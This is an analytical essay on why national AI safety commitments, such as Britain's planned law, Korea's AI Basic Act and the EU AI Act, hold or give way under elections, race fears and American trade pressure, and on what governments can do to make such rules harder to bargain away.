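| Commitment | Outcome | Most likely main cause | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| British law on the most powerful models | Delayed, with no bill published | Cannot be determined | December 2026 |
| British AI Safety Institute | Narrowed | Cannot be determined | February 2025 |
| South Korean AI Basic Act | Held, with fines delayed | Unready companies | January 2026 |
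| Canadian AI and Data Act | Dropped before adoption | Trudeau's resignation | January 2025 |
| Japanese AI Promotion Act | Held | | September 2025 |
| US order on AI | Repealed | Change of president | January 2025 |
| US voluntary accord | Tightened | Probably the incidents of 2026 | December 2026 |

Changes of leader clearly ended two of these commitments, and foreign threats clearly ended none. But that comparison understates the risk from foreign pressure, because every democracy holds elections, while Washington has made few specific demands about AI safety laws. The best-documented demand, the 2025 letter asking the EU to pause the AI Act, was followed by a delay that the EU would very likely have made anyway.

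A change of governing party is a fairer test of these commitments, and three of these countries have had one since the Bletchley summit of 2023. Only the change in the United States ended a commitment. Britain's Labour government kept the institute the Conservatives had founded and promised a law as well. South Korea's President Lee Jae-myung, who took over from the opposing party in June 2025, let the AI Basic Act take effect on time.

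The difference is partly due to who had supported each measure. Lee's party had voted for the Korean law, whereas Biden's order was one president's decision, and the opposition had campaigned against it. Three changes of power are too few to estimate how often such measures survive, but they suggest that a measure is most at risk from an election when only one side supported it.

The 2024 American election brought in a government that revoked Biden's AI order and has since pressed other countries over their technology rules. Another American election could therefore weaken or strengthen AI safety rules abroad.

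### Loosening rules for fear of losing a race

A government may weaken a safety rule even when no one threatens it, if it thinks the rule will make it fall behind. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails even as a national security policy. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, focuses on the United States and China. Arguments about falling behind don't always succeed. In 2025, supporters of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws said that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China, but the Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1.

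A simple model with invented numbers shows why the argument persuades governments. Two countries each have a safety rule. If only one drops its rule, it gains a technological lead worth 6 and the other loses 6. Each dropped rule also makes accidents and misuse more likely everywhere, which does harm of 4 to each country. If both drop their rules, neither gets a lead and each suffers harm of 8. In the second half of the table, the lead is worth only 1.5. All figures in the table are for one of the two countries.

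| This country's choice | Lead worth 6: rival keeps its rule | Lead worth 6: rival drops it | Lead worth 1.5: rival keeps its rule | Lead worth 1.5: rival drops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the rule | 0 | −10 | 0 | −5.5 |
| Drop the rule | 2 | −8 | −2.5 | −8 |

When the lead is worth 6, each country does better by dropping its rule, whatever its rival does. It gets 2 instead of 0 if the rival keeps its rule, and −8 instead of −10 if the rival drops it. Both countries therefore drop their rules and end at −8, although both would have had 0 if they had kept them. When the lead is worth 1.5, each country does better by keeping its rule, whatever its rival does, so even a selfish government would keep it without a promise from its rival.

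Abiri argues that the real world looks more like the second case. The argument challenges three assumptions behind deregulation:

- **The lead will last.** Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread too fast, and cites a measured gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.
- **Safety rules slow companies down a lot.** Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment, and that environmental standards helped carmakers such as Tesla and BYD.
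- **Racing ahead makes a country safer.** Abiri replies that it spreads tools for disinformation first, then for biological weapons, and finally leads governments to deploy systems they can't control.

The first reply is the most important and the easiest to challenge. Two systems can have similar test scores while one country has far more computing power to run and improve them. A lead of a few months could also grow if the leader's models speed up AI research. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers such rapid progress possible, which would make even a short lead valuable. There is little evidence about AI to support the second reply. Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, and a car factory that has to cut its emissions isn't under the same time pressure as an AI laboratory.

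Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, worries about the same dangers as Abiri but doubts that one state can act alone for long. A state that slows its own AI development risks falling behind, so almost any lasting restraint requires rivals to verify each other's conduct. On that view, governments have reason to fear a race because they can't check whether others have slowed down too.

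But Barnett mainly discusses limits on training powerful models, and says such checks matter less for legal liability or for reports on companies' safety practices. Most existing AI safety rules are of that milder kind. Reporting an incident takes a developer almost no time, and a two-week test delays it by two weeks. The race argument is much weaker against those rules than against a halt to training, although ministers often use it against both.

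Britain, Canada and Japan have no lead over the United States or China to protect, so the argument means something different for them. Reynolds called much of the race a contest between those two powers and warned against proposing rules "with no one to regulate", in Constantin's paraphrase. Countries in that position fear losing investment and access to other countries' models, so foreign governments can influence them more easily.

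### What the summit declarations dropped

| Summit | Who endorsed the main government text | What happened to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, but not China | Governments agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks |
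| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China, but not the United States or Britain | Safety became one aim among many, and the thresholds disappeared |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China | It emphasized access to AI and its benefits, with voluntary cooperation on security |

In Seoul, 16 companies also promised to publish the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that point. Governments were supposed to develop their own proposals for thresholds before the Paris summit, but they arrived without any. The Paris declaration dealt mainly with access, sustainability and jobs.

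American pressure doesn't explain that change well. France, the host, wanted to attract investment to its own AI industry, and diplomats had largely settled the text before Vance spoke. The United States still refused to sign, so weakening the safety language didn't win its support. Britain said the declaration lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little about national security, and denied that it was following Washington. Both countries endorsed the later New Delhi text, but it committed them to very little.

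Britain now wants to return to AI safety. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). His proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. He plans to pursue it when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026).

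Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government intends to seek that agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home. An agreement that included the United States would remove much of the risk Reynolds described. But the G20 works by consensus, so under this plan Washington could delay a British law without threatening anyone, by not agreeing to the compact.

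## What can a government do to make a rule harder to bargain away?

A government can put the rule in a statute that its political opponents also support, bring it into force soon, and give enforcement to a body that has no part in trade talks. These steps make a retreat slower and easier to notice, but they can't stop a legislature from repealing its own law. Counter-threats and coalitions could do more, but have achieved little so far. The EU appears never to have used its law against economic coercion, and President Donald Trump has rejected international control of AI.

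### Why some laws outlast the politicians who passed them

Berry, Burden and Howell, in *After Enactment* (2010), followed every US federal domestic program created between 1971 and 2003. Congress was more likely to end a program the more its own party balance had shifted since the program's creation. A law is therefore safer if the opposition voted for it, as South Korea's opposition did for the AI Basic Act.

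Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows major American reforms after they became law. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many tax breaks, but lawmakers gradually added new ones. Airline deregulation lasted. Congress abolished the agency that had controlled fares and routes, and airlines spent heavily on networks that only made sense in an open market. Patashnik concludes that a reform tends to last when it breaks up the institutions behind the old policy and leads companies to invest in the new one.

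An AI safety rule could create similar support. If developers must hire outside auditors, the auditors will have a financial reason to defend the rule, and developers that have built testing teams may not want rivals to avoid the expense. A requirement to publish a safety policy creates much less support because complying takes little investment.

Companies invest in compliance only if they expect the rule to take effect. Those that prepared early for the EU's high-risk AI rules gained little when the EU postponed them, and may wait longer next time. The start date therefore has to be early and realistic. A parliament could start incident reporting within weeks and add testing once the standards exist, so some of the law is already routine before a foreign government objects. Canada's digital services tax instead made three years of payments due on one day.

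### Can tied hands help a negotiator?

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator who cannot concede may get a better deal than one who can. If suspending a rule requires a vote in parliament, a minister under pressure to suspend it can truthfully say that the decision belongs to others, while a minister who could suspend it by decree would have to justify refusing. Robert Putnam argued in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) that the other side must offer more when a legislature would accept fewer deals, but he warned that the talks are also more likely to fail.

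The evidence is less encouraging than the theory. *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), a collection of case studies edited by Evans, Jacobson and Putnam, found that leaders seldom tied their own hands on purpose and that doing so seldom worked. Foreign governments can often tell whether a claimed constraint is real.

A rule is harder to bargain away when the government really lacks the power to trade it. The Dutch minister could trade away his own order on the chipmaker Nexperia but not the court's measures. Such constraints may still leave exporters facing tariffs. In the steel dispute, the EU kept its platform laws, but the American tariff also stayed in place.

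Negotiators may also promise a change that their legislature then fails to pass, as happened in Brazil in 1994 over patents and copyright. This keeps the old rules in place for longer, but the broken promise gives the other side a new grievance.

### Enforcement that ministers don't control

Many governments have made their central banks independent, partly because ministers are tempted to cut interest rates before elections. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, the number of times a government had replaced the bank's governor was a better predictor of inflation. A law that declares a regulator independent does little if the government can keep replacing the people who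 run it, as the United States has shown with the agencies behind its data transfer deal with the EU.

The European Commission both negotiates trade for the EU and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Giving enforcement to a separate agency with fixed terms and its own budget would end this double role, but the EU would have to reopen the Act to create the agency. Dividing the AI Office's few safety specialists between two bodies could also weaken enforcement more than American pressure has.

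A right to sue lets people outside the government force it to act, as Max Schrems did over data transfers. A breach of an AI safety duty may have no individual victim who could sue, but a group may be able to sue on the public's behalf, as the Urgenda foundation did in an environmental case against the Dutch state. In 2019 the Dutch supreme court upheld an order for the state to cut emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020.

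The AI Act is weaker in this respect. Anyone can complain to a national authority about a breach, and companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office, but a complaint doesn't oblige either body to impose a penalty. A legislature could give safety groups the right to ask a court to order an investigation. Ministers would then find it harder to stop enforcement quietly before a summit. Court action would still be slow, as it was in the data transfer cases.

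### The EU's law against economic coercion

The Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, is the 2023 law that allows the EU to restrict American services in return for coercion. It applies when another country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy. Trump's promise in July 2026 of a tariff and a reversal of Google's fine seems to fit that definition. The procedure has four steps:

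1. The Commission examines the case, normally within four months.
2. If it finds coercion, it asks the member states' governments to confirm this, normally within eight to ten weeks. At least 15 of the 27 must agree, and they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population.
3. The Commission asks the other country to stop and tries to negotiate.
4. If that fails, the Commission can draw up countermeasures, on which a committee of member states votes. They can include tariffs, limits on services and exclusion from public contracts.

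The first two steps can take six months, whereas Canada gave up its digital services tax two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Governments can also stop a finding of coercion by abstaining, which has the same effect as voting against it. Germany and Italy have about 32% of the EU's population, so they could block a finding if two other countries joined them and brought the total above 35%.

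European leaders have discussed using the law several times:

- **April 2025.** French ministers raised it after Trump announced worldwide tariffs. The EU prepared ordinary counter-tariffs instead and suspended them.
- **July 2025.** Trump threatened a 30% tariff on EU goods, and President Emmanuel Macron asked the Commission to speed up its preparations. The Turnberry trade deal ended that discussion two weeks later.
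- **October 2025.** Some leaders considered it against China's new rare earth controls. China suspended those after its truce with the United States.
- **January 2026.** Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his attempt to take over Greenland. Macron called for the instrument, and Trump dropped the threat within days.

The last case is the best evidence that talk of using the law might deter a threat. But financial markets had also fallen, and Trump had announced the outline of a deal on Greenland with NATO's secretary general, so nobody can say how much the European response mattered.

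Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, argue that the EU already has the tool it needs against coercion and that the obstacle is political. GTPO's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* proposes letting the Commission alone decide whether coercion has occurred, while member states keep control over the response. This would remove the first chance to block a case, but if member states then refused to retaliate, the EU would have publicly made an empty threat. The French edition, Fondation Robert Schuman's *Faire payer la coercition économique*, also calls for member states to share the costs of foreign retaliation. Sharing costs could matter more than changing the voting rule, because a country has good reason to hesitate if its winemakers or steelworkers would suffer alone.

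A counter-threat works by making the other side less likely to carry out its own threat, which lowers p in the bargaining condition. In the earlier invented example, a government stood to lose 20 from a penalty and 5 from yielding. It would yield at a 30% chance of the penalty, where its expected loss is 6, but hold out at 20%, where its expected loss is 4. But if the counter-threat also provoked the other side into preparing a penalty of 30, the expected loss at 20% would rise to 6 and the government would yield.

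That risk is considerable for the EU. In *Trade and Economic Coercion* (2026), a commentary for Bocconi University's policy institute (IEP@BU), the economist Italo Colantone notes that Europe depends on the United States for security and on China for many critical inputs. Either country could respond with measures more harmful than a tariff.

The Commission was due to propose another instrument on December 9, 2026. It would restrict access to the EU market before an investigation is complete, according to B.T.'s *EU-Kommission er snart klar med nyt handelsinstrument over for Kina* (2026). The trade commissioner called it neutral between countries, but observers expect it to mainly target unfair competition from China. Beijing threatened to retaliate a month before the proposal was due, according to Euronews' *China threatens retaliation as EU mulls trade “kill-switch”* (2026).

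### Who supports an international AI safety body?

If many countries adopt the same rule, Washington can't single out one of them so easily, and governments that give way can't expect much gain over their neighbors. A shared rule also gives each country something in return for its own restraint. On September 21, 2026, Finland and Norway published an appeal, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), with leaders and ministers from 18 other countries and the president of the European Commission. They asked for three things:

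- Companies should test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

Twenty-six countries had signed the appeal by September 25, according to *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (Perspektif, 2026), but the United States and China had not. Britain, Japan and India were also missing when *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed the absentees. The appeal demands "mandatory" testing from companies, but no government promised to pass a law. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both this appeal and, in November, the American-led San Francisco Declaration.

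Canada's proposal is more specific. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, wants a Technology Stability Board that would evaluate models before release (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). He raised it with his G7 and G20 counterparts. On December 3 he said the board needed to exist very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). The AI policy groups that wrote to the European Council also asked the EU to back the board.

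Prime Minister Mark Carney compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 after the financial crisis. The board recommends standards and governments check one another's progress, but it has no legal power over its members. Bank capital rules show how such a system can fail. Regulators agreed on the latest international standards, but in January 2025 Britain, under no threat from Washington, postponed its version by a year to see what the United States would do.

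Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). He has also dismissed as a "hoax" the idea that AI threatens human existence. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, responded that Brussels would keep seeking an agreement, Uuk reports in a summary of POLITICO's coverage.

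The EU renewed its effort after the midterm elections of November 2026, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Concern about AI and data centers was one reason they won, according to voter surveys cited by the Financial Times and summarized by Uuk. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said working with Congress offered an opening but would take time. Congress can pass an American safety law, but Trump could veto it, and only the administration can negotiate a pact. The new majority may be more useful for holding hearings on tariff threats than producing an agreement before 2029.

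Smaller steps are happening faster. Teige's *Finland's AI Safety Push* (2026) reports that governments, researchers and leading AI companies promised in a Paris declaration of November 9 to check whether the strongest models have dangerous abilities and to warn one another when something goes seriously wrong. Three days later, Britain and Norway agreed to cooperate on AI security and international governance in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a global framework within a year.

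Without the United States, an international body could test American models only with permission from the companies or Washington. Britain's institute ran into this problem in September. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China to support its G20 plan.

The two powers might find it easier to agree on methods than on shared testing. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) rates research on verification and shared protocols as the most suitable areas for cooperation. Testing whether an AI model can help someone build biological or nuclear weapons can expose national security secrets, so a joint board that ran such tests would face much stronger objections. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on methods during the Cold War,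 when they jointly tested ways of verifying limits on nuclear weapons.

### Thresholds and equivalent rules

A government can also write a rule that is harder to call discriminatory. The EU AI Act's extra safety duties start at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to danger, and better training methods can produce the same abilities with less of it. A capability threshold would instead apply the duties to any model that can do something specific, such as break into well-defended computer systems without human help, whether the model comes from California, Hangzhou or Paris.

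Basing a rule on a model's capabilities answers the charge that it targets American companies on purpose. The rule would still mostly affect American companies, because they build most of the strongest models, and Section 301 also covers neutral rules that Washington considers unreasonable. Models must also be tested before anyone knows whether the duties apply. A workable compromise is to use computing power to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide which need safeguards. The AI Act partly allows this already, since the Commission can extend duties to a model below the computing threshold because of its capabilities.

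A government could make a concession without repealing its rule by recognizing American tests as equivalent, as in the settlement over meatpacking standards. But those tests may be weak or become weaker. Aviation regulators around the world relied heavily on American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, much of which the American regulator had delegated to Boeing. After two crashes killed 346 people, the European regulator carried out its own review before letting the plane fly again.

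A regulator that recognizes foreign AI tests should see the results, keep the power to retest, and withdraw recognition if the foreign rule lapses. Aviation regulators were late to learn the value of such conditions. The White House accord of September 2026 would be a poor basis for permanent recognition, because a president can abandon it. The EU could accept individual audit reports under the accord if they provide the information EU law requires.

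### Could a protected rule lock in a mistake?

Protections that stop a foreign government from weakening a good rule also make a bad rule harder to fix. David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments know too little about its effects to regulate it well, and by the time they know more, the technology is hard to change. An AI safety test that made sense two years ago may now miss the main danger. Strong protection for an outdated rule could even reduce safety by taking up specialists' time.

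The Digital Omnibus on AI gives this objection some support. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the amendment mainly postponed them instead of correcting them. Whether or not they are too demanding, postponing them does not improve them. Delay appeals to governments under pressure because they can agree on a new date without agreeing on what is wrong with the rule.

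Review clauses meet much of the objection if the rule stays in force during the review. A sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, is riskier. The law can lapse through deadlock alone, as the American surveillance law Section 702 did, and a foreign government can use the expiry date as a deadline in bargaining.

The AI Act, as adopted, requires the Commission to review the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses every year and lets it update the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law, unless Parliament or the member states object. That flexibility helps the law keep up with the technology, but it could also let the Commission quietly raise the threshold as a favor in a trade deal. The EU could reduce that risk by requiring the Act's scientific panel to publish an opinion before any change that frees a model from its duties. The Commission could still overrule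 the panel, but it would have to do so publicly.
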